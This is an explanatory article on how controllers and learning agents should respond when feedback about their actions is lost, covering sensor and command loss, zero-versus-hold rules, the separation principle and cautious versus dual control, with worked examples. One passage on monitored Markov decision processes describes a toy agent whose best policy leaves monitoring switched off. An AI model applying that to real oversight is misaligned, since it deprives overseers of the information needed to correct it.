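# Should an AI system act less when it stops receiving feedback about its effects?

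## What losing feedback means, and what acting less can mean

Feedback is information about an action's effects that returns to whatever chose the action and shapes its next choice. Thermostats, autopilots and software agents built on language models all depend on feedback, and all of them lose it from time to time, such as when a sensor fails, a confirmation never arrives, or nobody scores the result. Control engineers have studied how a machine should act while it is still unsure of its own effects since the early 1960s. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical scores for its actions, later studied much the same problem in different terms. Acting less is an intuitive response to lost feedback, and whether it is a good one depends on which information is missing and how the world changes in the meantime.

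A heating thermostat set to 21 °C switches the boiler on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. If the temperature sensor gets stuck at 19 °C, the boiler runs all night, even after the room has passed 25 °C. No alarm sounds, because 19 °C is an ordinary reading. If the sensor gets stuck at 22 °C instead, the boiler stays off and the house goes cold.

*Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (Pergantis, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) describes a loss of feedback in an occupied test house. The team's program calculated cooling set-points and sent one to a smart thermostat every hour. When the thermostat dropped off the Wi-Fi network, the manufacturer's cloud service kept returning the last reading it had received, which made the outages hard to diagnose. The team lost seven of sixty test days to these outages in the summer of 2023.

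### The parts of a control loop

In control engineering, the room is the plant, the system the controller acts on. The thermostat's program is the controller, the thermometer is the sensor, and the boiler is the actuator, which turns a decision into a physical effect. Anything else that affects the plant, such as an open window, is a disturbance. The state is the set of numbers that "summarizes everything about the past that is relevant to the future", in the words of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. For a simple room, the state may be just the temperature.

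*Overview*, the first chapter of a feedback-control textbook from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, explains closed-loop and open-loop control using a car on a straight road. A driver who watches the road and corrects the steering is using closed-loop control, because each action depends on measured results. Driving with eyes closed is open-loop control, since the driver steers without those measurements.

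Definitions of open-loop control differ slightly. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a companion site to a control textbook, calls a system open loop when the connection between controller and plant no longer forms a cycle. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback* calls control open loop if the controller does not use a measurement of the output it controls. Only the second definition covers the frozen thermostat. Its wiring is intact and it still sends a reading every minute, but nothing the boiler does can change that reading.

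### Why doing nothing is a choice

A model with a single state is enough to show how much hangs on the plant. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use this one as their toy problem:

next state = a·x + b·u + noise

Here x is the current state, measured as the distance from the target, and u is the action. The number b is the plant gain, that is, how far one unit of action moves the plant. The number a describes what the plant does when left alone. With a = 0.9, a tenth of any deviation disappears at each step; such a plant settles by itself, and engineers call it open-loop stable. With a = 1.2, every deviation grows by a fifth per step. Starting one unit off target, with no action and no noise, the two plants go like this:

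| Steps without action | Deviation, a = 0.9 | Deviation, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 6.19 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 38.3 |

Noise widens the difference. If each step adds a random push with a standard deviation of 1, the spread of the settling plant levels off at about 2.3, while the spread of the drifting plant is about 9 after ten steps and 58 after twenty. Even a perfect model cannot predict these pushes, and the drifting plant multiplies each of them. This is why *Overview* can state that open-loop control never stabilises an unstable plant.

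Doing nothing is therefore a decision to let the deviation grow when a = 1.2, and to accept wherever the disturbances leave the plant when a = 0.9, which may be a bad place. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated 20 ventilated zones over 30 days, with a controller that boosts the ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. The concentration in this model settles by itself, because the coefficient on its previous value works out to about 0.72. Even so, with no boost it averaged 1,416 parts per million and was above the threshold 48.2% of the time, compared with 41.3% under an ideal controller with access to the true concentration.

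Bad sensing did far less damage in the same simulation. A controller that used the raw sensor, and repeated its previous action whenever a reading was missing, differed from the ideal one on 2.59% of decisions, or 7.00% with eight times the normal sensor drift. Air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed in either case. However, Saad Saoud counted a change in time above the threshold as material only if it was at least two percentage points, which is more than a quarter of everything the ideal controller achieved. The building is also invented, and its parameters were not fitted to a real one. Sensor failures don't send a building out of control, but they can still waste a lot of fuel. *Sensor Incipient Fault Impacts on Building Energy Performance* (2023), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports 3,600 simulations of slowly developing sensor faults, in which heating energy ranged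 from 66.5% below the baseline to 314.4% above it.

### Four kinds of loss

In terms of the equation, a controller can lose x, lose track of u, lose the score that measures how good x is, or receive a false value for x.

The simplest case is losing x, as when the thermometer's battery dies and no reading arrives. A controller with good values for a and b can still estimate x from its own past actions. The spreads given above are then exactly its forecast errors, which are bounded at about 2.3 for the settling plant and unbounded for the drifting one. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), on heavy wheeled robots, accordingly assumes only that a robot may keep operating through a brief loss of a wheel-speed sensor.

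Losing track of u means that the controller sent a command and has no information about whether the plant received it. *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* (Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2007) treats lost commands separately from lost measurements, and distinguishes two kinds of link, named after the internet protocols they resemble. A TCP-like link acknowledges each command that arrives. A UDP-like link sends no acknowledgement, so the controller must choose its next command without information about whether the last one moved the plant by b·u or by zero. *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* (2019) points out that acknowledgements are not used to resend lost commands, because a command would be out of date by the time it could be sent again. They are useful only for the information they give the controller, and the same paper proves that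 control performs worse without them.

The third loss arises mainly in reinforcement learning, where a reward is the number that scores the outcome of an action. A policy is the rule by which the learner, or agent, picks an action in each state. A value function gives the total reward expected from a state onward under a given policy, usually with later rewards discounted. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ lies between 0 and 1. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent always sees its rewards, but in practice it often doesn't. For example, a cleaning robot may see the floor perfectly but not know whether the owner is satisfied.

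*Beyond Optimism* (2024) uses a version of the model called the monitored Markov decision process, in which the agent sometimes receives the symbol ⊥, for "unobservable", instead of a numerical reward. This differs from receiving a reward of zero, and from sparse rewards, where the agent sees every reward but most are uninformative. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, for a penalty. Its best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell and leave monitoring off, because the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it. An agent that recorded the missing reward as zero would learn that the best cell was worthless. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses the harder case in which the agent can never observe some rewards.

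A feedback channel can also keep sending data that are wrong. *Tureis* (2026), a system for smart-home sensors, divides faults into fail-stop faults and faults in which data keep coming. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), a fault vocabulary for ventilation and air conditioning, separates bias (a constant error), drift (an error that grows) and freeze (a constant reading while the true value changes). Freezes are hard to catch because the stuck value may lie well inside the normal range, as the formal definition in *Tureis* allows. For example, Saad Saoud's most elaborate controller discards readings outside 380 to 5,000 parts per million and jumps of more than 800, but a reading frozen at 700 passes both checks.

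An unchanging reading does not prove a fault either. Pergantis and colleagues found that their thermostat, while online, reported an almost constant temperature overnight when the air conditioning was off, although other sensors in the house drifted by a couple of degrees. A silent failure is a fault that returns a normal-looking result and no error message. Software agents lose feedback this way when a tool returns plausible but wrong data.

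One breakdown can cause several of these losses at once. When the thermostat in the test house went offline, its measurements stopped and the hourly set-points no longer reached it. The cloud service then substituted an old number for both.

### Silence, delay and "nothing happened"

A missing message can have different causes, which call for different actions. In *State Estimation over Broadcast and Multi-Access Channels in an Unreliable Regime* (2023), the receiver gets nothing either when a packet is lost or when the sender does not transmit. Suppose a sensor has something to report in half of all time steps, and the link drops one message in five. The receiver then hears nothing in 60% of steps, and one in six of these silences is due to a lost report. On a perfect link, silence would be good evidence that nothing worth reporting had occurred. *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based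 State Estimation* (2016) uses the term "negative information" for such evidence.

Delay adds to the problem, because a late message looks the same as a lost one until it arrives. If a network has no upper limit on delay, waiting longer cannot show that a message is lost, so any timeout is a guess. Acknowledgements do not solve this, because they can be lost too. *Remote State Estimation over Unreliable Channels with Unreliable Feedback* (2025) analyses such links, where a sender that receives no acknowledgement cannot tell whether the message was lost or only the acknowledgement was. The sender can safely repeat a command such as "set the target to 21 °C", but repeating "raise the target by one degree" may raise it by two.

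Some systems represent a missing signal the same way as a real reading. In the equations of the wheeled-robot study, a speed sensor with no signal contributes a reading of zero, which is also the correct reading for a stationary wheel. A controller that treated this zero as a real measurement would apply more power.

### What a system can do instead

The possible responses differ in what they need in order to work:

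| Response | What the system does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue on a forecast | Acts on a predicted state, or plays back actions computed earlier | A model that still fits the plant |
| Hold the last action | Repeats its most recent action | Conditions that have barely changed |
| Weaken the action | Acts in the same direction with less force | A plant that tolerates slow correction |
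| Probe | Chooses an action partly for what its result will reveal | A channel that can bring the result back |
| Ask | Requests a measurement, a score or an instruction | Somebody able to answer in time |
| Fall back to a safe default | Switches to an action or state acceptable without further feedback | A default that really is acceptable for this plant |
| Halt | Stops acting | A plant that settles, or somebody to take over |
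| Stop learning | Goes on acting by its existing rule and no longer updates it | A rule that was good before the loss |

Several of these are old engineering practices. In *Optimal Sequence-Based LQG Control over TCP-like Networks Subject to Random Transmission Delays*, Fischer, Hekler and colleagues (2012) have the controller send a sequence of predicted inputs each time, so that the actuator has inputs to use when the next message fails to arrive. Pergantis and colleagues propose the same solution for their thermostat, which would store all the set-points for the forecast period. When Saad Saoud's elaborate controller has no usable carbon dioxide estimate, it boosts the ventilation if the zone is at least half full. In *Beyond Optimism*, asking for feedback can be an action like any other, with a penalty attached.

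"Acting less" covers only part of the table, and it is ambiguous even there. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compared an actuator that does nothing when a command goes missing with one that repeats the previous command, and found that neither is always better. The scalar plant helps show why. Suppose a = 0.9, b = 1 and the plant is one unit too high. An action of −0.9 removes the deviation in a single step. Repeating that action then drives the plant toward −9, whereas no action would have left it near zero. But if the last action was offsetting a house's steady heat loss, it is right to repeat it, because dropping it would let the house go cold. Halting is also ambiguous, since *Development of FDD-ON* lists a controller that stops working as a fault.

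An unstable plant limits how far the controller can be weakened. Suppose the controller still measures x and applies u = −k·x, where k is the controller gain. With b = 1, the deviation is multiplied by a − k at each step. For a = 1.2, a gain of 1.2 removes the deviation in one step, and half that gain still removes 40% of it per step. Below k = 0.2, a sixth of full strength, the deviation grows even with the controller acting. For a = 0.9, the deviation shrinks without any control, so k can fall to zero.

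The discussion so far assumes that b is known. A controller that has only an estimate of b can treat it as the true value, which is called certainty equivalence. With a = 1.2 and an estimate of 1 for b, it applies u = −1.2·x. This stabilizes the plant if the true b is between about 0.17 and 1.83. If the true b is 2, each correction overshoots the target and leaves a deviation a fifth larger on the other side. In the technical sense, caution means weakening the action because b is uncertain, and probing means acting partly to learn b. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) gives each its own term in the cost of an action. In its worked example, a larger first action raises the caution term and lowers the probing term.

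## Theorems for a system whose dynamics are known

Caution and probing are responses to doubt about b, the strength of the controller's own actions. A large body of control theory assumes instead that the controller has exact values for a and b, but that some measurements, or some commands on their way to the plant, are lost. Under these assumptions, one can prove whether a controller should act less when it loses feedback. The answer is no when measurements are lost. When commands are lost, it depends on what the actuator does in the gap and whether the controller is notified of the loss.

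### Why uncertainty about the state leaves the gain unchanged

The theorems belong to linear-quadratic control. "Linear" describes plants like the one-state model above, whose next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action. "Quadratic" describes the cost, here x² + r·u² at each step, where r is the price of control. Squaring makes a deviation of 10 a hundred times as bad as a deviation of 1. For b = 1, the rule with the lowest total cost is u = −k·x, with

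k = a·s / (s + r), where s = 1 + a²·r·s / (s + r)

Ignoring noise, s is the total future penalty for starting one unit off target. With a = 1.2 and r = 0.52, s is 1.56 and the controller gain k is 0.9. If control carries no penalty (r = 0), k rises to 1.2, and one command removes the whole deviation.

A real controller has noisy or incomplete readings instead of x. It can compute an estimate x̂ with a Kalman filter, which forecasts the state from the model and corrects the forecast with each new reading. By the separation principle, the best rule is then u = −k·x̂, with the same k. An engineer can therefore design the filter without considering the costs, and the gain k without considering the quality of the sensors. This rule is certainty equivalence, which is proven optimal here rather than used as a shortcut.

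The proof turns on one cancellation. Any command other than the ideal −k·x adds a penalty proportional to (u + k·x)². A controller that has only an estimate faces an average penalty of

(u + k·x̂)² + k²·P

where P is the variance of the estimation error. Choosing u = −k·x̂ removes the squared bracket. No command can reduce k²·P, because a command shifts the plant and the forecast by the same amount and drops out of the difference between them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the continuous-time version of this argument, in which the leftover cost likewise depends on the estimation uncertainty and not on the control policy. Poor information is expensive, in other words, but a weaker command does not make it any cheaper.

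The result is harder to prove than this sketch suggests. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), early treatments did not account for the non-Gaussian signals that a nonlinear control law would produce, which undermine the usual derivation. The principle does not need Gaussian noise. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves it for initial states with any distribution, and attributes it to linear dynamics, linear observations and a quadratic cost.

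### Acting without measurements

Suppose a = 1.2, b = 1 and k = 0.9, each step adds noise with a variance of 1, and the sensor fails just after an exact reading of 10. The controller then uses its forecast in place of readings. The forecast includes each command's intended effect, so the forecast deviation falls to 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 of its previous value at each step, and the commands shrink at the same rate.

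| Steps since the last reading | Forecast deviation | Command | Error variance | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −2.7 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.81 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.24 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.07 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 11.8 | 3.4 |

This controller's gain stays constant however long it goes without a reading. Its commands shrink because the forecast deviation shrinks, which may look like growing caution to an observer. Meanwhile, the error variance is multiplied by 1.44 and then increases by 1 at every step. If the sensor recovers after five steps and shows a typical deviation of 3.4, the next command jumps from 0.02 to about 3.

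Weakening the commands would make things worse. With half the gain, the error variance after five steps is still 11.8, but 2.4 units of the original deviation also remain, so the expected squared deviation rises from 11.8 to 17.4. With no commands, it is about 631.

Occasional readings can stop this growth if they come often enough. *Networked Control Systems*, by Hespanha and Mesquita, surveys the conditions. For a one-state plant whose link drops readings independently, the expected error variance stays bounded if the loss probability is below 1/a², which is 0.694 for a = 1.2. When losses come in bursts, the chance that an outage ends at the next step must exceed 1 − 1/a², or 0.306, so the average outage must be shorter than about 3.3 steps. This limit doesn't depend on how rarely outages begin, because even rare outages can last long enough to make the average error variance grow without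 bound.

### Zero or hold

Commands can also be lost while the readings still arrive. For this case, Schenato compares an actuator that does nothing when a command is lost with one that repeats its last input. The comparison can be worked through by hand for a single state x. The controller measures x exactly and sends −k·x over a link that loses each command independently with probability p. The plant starts one unit off target, there is no noise, and the cost counts only inputs that the actuator applies.

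With free control and the zero rule, the best gain is a. Any command that gets through ends the episode, so a deviation survives a step only if the command goes missing, and in that case its square grows by a². The expected squared deviation therefore multiplies by p·a² at each step, and the total cost is

1 + p·a² + (p·a²)² + … = 1 / (1 − p·a²)

For a = 1.2 and half the commands lost, this is 3.57. The best gain does not depend on p, so it can be chosen without knowing the loss rate or whether that rate is constant.

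Holding is more awkward, because a repeated full-strength command overshoots the target. The controller therefore has to weaken every command in advance, in case the actuator applies it several times. Schenato's best gain under the hold rule is

k = (1 − p)·a / (1 + p·a)

which is 0.375 at 50% loss, less than a third of the gain under the zero rule. Applied once, this weak command leaves a deviation of 0.825. Applied four times running, it leaves 0.06, and a fifth application overshoots to −0.30. The total cost is (1 − p²·a²)/(1 − p·a²)², or 8.16, more than twice the cost of doing nothing in the gaps.

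Both formulas give a finite expected cost only when p is below 1/a². For a = 1.2, neither rule can keep the expected cost finite once the link loses 69.4% of commands or more. At 75% loss under the zero rule, the expected cost is infinite even though 94% of runs reach the target within ten steps and every run reaches it eventually. This happens because the cost of an outage grows with its length faster than its probability falls.

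The ranking can reverse when control is penalized. The table compares no penalty with a penalty of r = 10, using Schenato's equations for a = 1.2.

| Commands lost | Free control, zero | Free control, hold | r = 10, zero | r = 10, hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.17 | 1.35 | 7.81 | 7.42 |
| 50% | 3.57 | 8.16 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 65% | 15.6 | 95.6 | 86 | 148 |

Whether zeroing or holding the input works better depends on what the missing command would have been. The ideal command is multiplied by a − k at each step. When control is unpenalized, this factor is zero, so doing nothing is exactly right after a successful command. With a control penalty of r = 10 and no losses, k is 0.49 and the factor is 0.71. The missing command would have been 71% of the previous one, which is closer to a repeat than to zero. Near the stability limit, the gaps between successful commands become long, so the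 held input becomes outdated and zeroing works better again.

Losses also affect how strong the controller's commands should be, but they do not always call for weaker ones. With r = 10, the best gain under the zero rule rises from 0.49 on a perfect link to 1.08 at 65% loss, because each command that arrives has to make up for those that did not. Under the hold rule, it falls to 0.23.

In these equations, u = 0 is the input that would keep an undisturbed plant at its target. For a heated house in winter, that means the boiler runs at its usual output, not that it is switched off.

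### Rules between zero and hold

An actuator can also apply a fraction φ of its previous input after each loss, so that φ = 0 is the zero rule and φ = 1 is the hold rule. Zacchia Lun, Smarra and D'Innocenzo (2025), in *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation*, tested this on a simulated rotary inverted pendulum, in which a motor swings an arm to balance a rod that would otherwise fall. The controller sends twelve commands a second over a wireless link that suffers from Wi-Fi interference. About 91% of commands arrive overall, but the link moves between four conditions, and the share that gets through ranges from 2.6% in the worst to 99.5% in the best. For each φ, the team calculated the best gains and the resulting long-run cost:

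| Fraction φ of the last input | Long-run average cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000505 |
| 0.1 | 0.000511 |
| 0.3 | 0.000562 |
| 0.5 | 0.000710 |
| 0.7 | 0.001195 |
| 0.9 | 0.005389 |
| 1 | 0.519529 |

The control cost of holding is about a thousand times that of doing nothing. Ranking the settings by stability gives a different order. The team's stability measure must be below 1, and lower values mean faster recovery from disturbances. It is 0.984 for doing nothing (φ = 0), 0.993 for holding (φ = 1), and lowest, at 0.980, for φ = 0.921. That last setting has fifteen times the control cost of doing nothing, which seems a large increase for a small gain in stability. Zacchia Lun and colleagues leave the choice to the designer's priorities. They have no formula for the best φ, and their numbers come from one pendulum on one channel.

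With an exact model, the controller can do better than a fixed fraction by sending a planned sequence of inputs ahead, as in the work of Fischer and colleagues. In the one-state example with k = 0.9, each planned command is 30% of the one before, so the plan amounts to φ = 0.3. Fischer and colleagues prove that the separation principle still holds for such sequences, provided the network acknowledges what it delivers.

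A long enough outage outlasts any plan, and the designer then faces the choice between zero and hold again. Designs differ in what the actuator does at that point. In Fischer and colleagues' scheme, it switches to a fixed default input. In *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026), it repeats the last planned input until a new message arrives, and in *Bandwidth reduction methods for packetized MPC over lossy networks* (2026), it switches to an auxiliary control law. In the last design, the actuator also checks each new plan and discards it if the controller computed it from a wrong estimate.

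### Acknowledged and unacknowledged commands

Separation depends on the command cancelling out of the estimation error, which happens only if the controller knows what the actuator applied. On a TCP-like link, acknowledgements provide this information, and Schenato and colleagues prove that separation holds even when the link loses both readings and commands. The best rule is still to multiply the estimate by a fixed gain.

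On a UDP-like link the cancellation fails. The controller can only assume that a command had its average effect, (1 − p)·u, while the plant received either all of u or none of it. With b = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the error variance at the next step is

a²·P + p·(1 − p)·u² + 1

The middle term grows with the square of the command. If half the commands go missing, a command of −9 adds 20.25 to the variance, about twenty times as much as the noise. A strong command now makes the state more uncertain, which gives the controller a new reason to hold back. Estimation and control must therefore be solved together, and Schenato and colleagues show by a counterexample that the optimal command is in general not proportional to the state estimate.

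They do solve the case in which every reading that arrives is exact, and there the best rule is again a fixed gain. Their equations give these results for a = 1.2, free control, unit noise and equal loss rates for readings and commands:

| Loss on each link | Gain, acknowledged | Gain, unacknowledged | Average cost, acknowledged | Average cost, unacknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
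| 50% | 1.20 | 0.83 | 8.2 | 32.4 |
| 60% | 1.20 | none keeps the cost finite | 26.0 | infinite |

Without acknowledgements, the loss limit drops from 69% to 53%. The two kinds of link hardly differ at low loss rates, so Schenato and colleagues consider the simpler unacknowledged link attractive when losses are moderate.

*Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* contains a proof that, without acknowledgements, a controller that reads the full state at every step performs worse and uses smaller commands. The proof needs a correction because the paper's cost for the acknowledged case omits the variance that lost commands add to the future state. In the equations of Schenato and colleagues, acknowledgements make no difference if every reading arrives and is exact, because the next reading already includes the effect of the last command. Acknowledgements can never raise the lowest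 achievable cost, since a controller can ignore them. They lower it when readings are lost as well as commands, and at loss rates between 53% and 69% in the example, the plant can be stabilised only with acknowledgements.

Separation still fails when some acknowledgements are lost. *LQG Control Over Lossy TCP-like Networks With Probabilistic Packet Acknowledgements*, by Garone, Sinopoli and Casavola, shows that this loss makes the best control law nonlinear. Each command that may or may not have arrived doubles the number of possible histories, so ten such commands leave 1,024. Hespanha and Mesquita advise avoiding the problem by putting the controller next to the actuator.

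### How far the theorems reach

The most fragile assumption is that the model is exact. If the blind controller from the earlier table runs without noise and the true value of a is 1.3 instead of 1.2, an error of about 8%, the deviation falls from 10 to about 2.4 in three steps and then starts to grow. After ten steps it is 13.8, larger than at the start, while the forecast and the commands are practically zero. An error in b can do similar harm, and the separation principle does not cover a controller that is unsure of b.

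Assuming that losses are independent is another convenience. Zacchia Lun and colleagues also tried a gain designed for independent losses with the same 91% average. It was unstable on their bursty link, with a stability measure of 1.043. Ordinary testing might have missed this. In a million simulated one-minute runs, the unstable design had the lowest average cost of the three controllers they compared when they excluded the 0.05% of runs with the longest outage, sixteen lost commands in a row. With those runs included, its average cost was slightly higher than the new controller's. Some engineers avoid probabilities and instead assume a hard limit on the pattern of losses. *Robust performance for switched systems with constrained switching* (2024) explains that they need such a limit because no controller can guarantee stability if the plant is not stable by itself and nothing restricts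 the losses.

The quadratic cost may be the assumption that matters most for safety. It treats every deviation as something the controller can undo later for a known penalty. Suppose the plant breaks if it strays more than five units from its target. With the controller in the table, the plant has about a 15% chance of being outside that range after five steps without a reading, and about a 59% chance after ten. The separation principle still gives the same gain, because the formula assigns a deviation of 5.1 a cost of 26 whether or not the plant breaks. The theorems also assign no cost to halting, which can itself cause lasting harm in a real machine. Irreversible damage may be a good reason for a controller to stop early, or to keep the plant far from its breaking point while readings still arrive, but a quadratic cost cannot represent such damage.

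## Theorems on caution when the effect of an action is uncertain

The separation principle covers uncertainty about the state x. Uncertainty about the plant gain b has a different effect because b multiplies the command, so a stronger command makes the next state harder to predict. This gives the controller a reason to use weaker commands, which a failed sensor alone does not. For a single step, a short formula gives how much weaker the command should be. Over many steps, the same formula can be optimal or can lead to bad results, depending on whether the controller could have learned b and whether the plant settles without control.

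### The cautious rule

Suppose the controller measures x exactly and has an estimate of b with mean m and variance P. After a command u, the next state averages a·x + m·u, and the doubt about b spreads it around that average with a variance of P·u². The expected squared deviation is

(a·x + m·u)² + P·u² + noise variance

The squared bracket favours a command that cancels the whole deviation, while P·u² favours no command at all. The expression is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where m·(a·x + m·u) + P·u = 0, which gives

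u = −a·m·x / (m² + P)

The certainty-equivalent command is −a·x/m, which does not depend on P. Multiplying it by m²/(m² + P) gives the cautious command. The table shows both commands for a = 1.2, x = 1 and m = 1, with noise left out.

| Variance P | Cautious command | Certainty-equivalent command | Expected squared deviation, cautious | Expected squared deviation, certainty-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
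| 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.96 | −1.2 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 4 | −0.24 | −1.2 | 1.15 | 5.76 |

Doing nothing gives 1.44. Certainty equivalence is therefore no better than doing nothing when P = 1, and four times worse when P = 4. The cautious command is better than doing nothing on this measure unless m is zero, but only slightly better when P = 4.

Klenske and Hennig also include a penalty r on control, and their cautious rule divides by r + m² + P. Uncertainty about the gain therefore has exactly the same effect on the command as a larger penalty on control.

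Doubt about a has no such effect if errors in a and b are uncorrelated. The variance of a then adds a loss that no command can change, and the rule uses the mean of a. If the errors are correlated, their covariance is added to the product a·m in the formula. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2025), taught at the Technical University of Denmark, includes this correction in a more general control law. The correction can make the command stronger. With P = 0.25 and a covariance of 0.4, the cautious command is −1.28, slightly stronger than the certainty-equivalent command, because a plant that drifts away faster than expected then probably also responds more strongly than expected.

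Weakening the command gives more protection against a plant that responds too strongly but less against one that responds too weakly. Suppose b is constant and the controller never learns it, so the controller keeps applying the same multiple of x. The next table gives the true gains for which the deviation shrinks when m = 1 in both rules.

| Variance P assumed by the rule | Unstable plant, a = 1.2 | Settling plant, a = 0.9 |
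|---|---|---|
| 0 (certainty equivalence) | 0.17 to 1.83 | −0.11 to 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 to 2.29 | −0.14 to 2.64 |
| 1 | 0.33 to 3.67 | −0.22 to 4.22 |
| 4 | 0.83 to 9.17 | −0.56 to 10.6 |

For the settling plant, caution only widens the range of true gains at which the deviation shrinks, but for the unstable plant it raises both ends of that range. If the unstable plant's true gain is 0.5, certainty equivalence removes 40% of the deviation at each step, whereas the cautious rule with P = 4 lets it grow by 8%. If the true gain is 3, the cautious rule removes about half the deviation per step, and certainty equivalence more than doubles it.

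If the controller's uncertainty is justified, caution is still the better choice. When b follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 4, the cautious rule is about 53% likely to stabilize the unstable plant, compared with 32% for certainty equivalence. But most of the plants it fails to stabilize respond weakly or in the wrong direction, and a weak command does little to reveal which.

### Turn-off

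A controller learns b by comparing what its command did with what the plant would have done anyway. If the noise in this comparison has variance Q, and b drifts between steps by a random amount with variance V, the variance of the estimate changes as follows:

new P = P·Q / (Q + u²·P) + V

With u = 0, the fraction equals P, so the controller learns nothing and the drift raises the variance by V. A weak command leaves the fraction only slightly below P. If that reduction is smaller than V, the variance still rises, and the cautious rule makes the next command even weaker, an effect engineers call turn-off.

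Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, a report to the US Air Force, includes a small example. The next state is 1 + b·u, so the controller has to cancel a constant offset of 1. Its estimate of b is 0.05 with a variance of 0.5, and Q and V are both 0.1. The cautious command is −0.1, which reduces the expected squared deviation from 1 to 0.995. The variance falls to 0.48 through learning and then rises to 0.58 through drift. If the estimate stays at 0.05, the next commands go like this:

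| Step | Variance before the command | Cautious command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.58 | −0.086 |
| 2 | 0.65 | −0.076 |
| 3 | 0.73 | −0.068 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.062 |

Each command reduces the variance by about 0.025, and each drift step increases it by 0.1. A command of −0.6 at the start would have cut the variance to 0.28 but made the next step slightly worse. Dual control involves weighing this kind of trade-off.

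Turn-off need not last, because the controller may recover by chance. Every noisy reading also shifts the estimate, typically by about 0.15 after the first command in this example. The estimate is so close to zero that a shift of that size can make the next command several times stronger and restart learning.

On an unstable plant, the growing deviation eventually ends the quiet spell. Klenske and Hennig write that under extreme uncertainty the system will "never learn or act, even for large" deviations. That is true in the limit of infinite variance. With a finite variance, the cautious command is still proportional to x, so it grows as the plant drifts away, until it is strong enough to reveal b. Suppose a = 1.2, the true gain is 0.2 and does not drift, and the controller's estimate is also 0.2, but with a variance of 4. With Q = 1, and leaving out the random pushes on the plant and the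 estimate, the controller behaves as follows:

| Step | Deviation | Variance of the gain estimate | Cautious command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.4 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 0.92 | −1.3 |
| 12 | 6.7 | 0.06 | −17 |
| 13 | 4.7 | 0.003 | −26 |
| 14 | 0.4 | 0.001 | −2.5 |

The deviation grows almost sevenfold, and then the commands increase sharply. Certainty equivalence would have removed the deviation at once with a command of −6, less than a quarter the size of the cautious controller's largest command. But this would have worked only because the estimate was right. If the true gain had been 2, the same command would have pushed the plant almost eleven units to the other side.

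Turn-off does much less damage on a plant that settles without control, because the deviation levels off. With a = 0.9 and a noise variance of 1, the standard deviation levels off at about 2.3, compared with 1 under perfect control.

### Turn-off in simulations

Klenske and Hennig trace turn-off to work by Aoki from 1967. In 1971 the Lund Institute of Technology published a report on it, Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. The best-known tests came later and concerned helicopters, whose rotors shake the cabin. Higher harmonic control adds small, fast movements to the rotor blades to cancel the vibration, and the controller has to learn how strongly each movement affects it.

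Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985), in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, simulated this with a simplified linear model whose parameters were constant but unknown to the controller. The cautious controller turned off "in many instances". A dual controller, which also takes into account what a command will reveal, avoided this and outperformed both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent controllers in statistical tests. Mookerjee (1988), in *Dual adaptive control*, a report for NASA, adds that the cautious controller's estimates converged slowly. *An investigation of adaptive controllers for helicopter vibration*, which covers linear and nonlinear models, reports that the cautious controller can sometimes fail to control the vibration acceptably.

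Turn-off can occur even when the parameters do not drift, as in the 1985 study. If b is constant, the variance cannot rise, but it may fall so slowly that the controller does almost nothing for a long time. In Bar-Shalom's example with V = 0 and a starting variance of 1, halving the variance takes about 20 commands if the estimate stays at 0.05.

Bar-Shalom's report also contains 100 simulated runs of 40 steps for each of several versions of this example. The dual controller had the lowest average loss, but the report describes the average improvement as relatively small for the noise levels used. The dual controller's main advantage was in the runs where the cautious controller performed unacceptably. Such failures can be hard to see in an average, since a controller that turns off in a few runs may do almost as well on average as one that never does.

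The design of the constant-gain runs also puts caution at a disadvantage. The controllers started with an estimate equal to the true gain, 0.05, but with a variance of 1. A controller that treated the estimate as exact would have sent −20 and cancelled the offset immediately. These runs therefore show how much caution hurts performance when the estimate is right, but cannot show how much it helps when the estimate is wrong.

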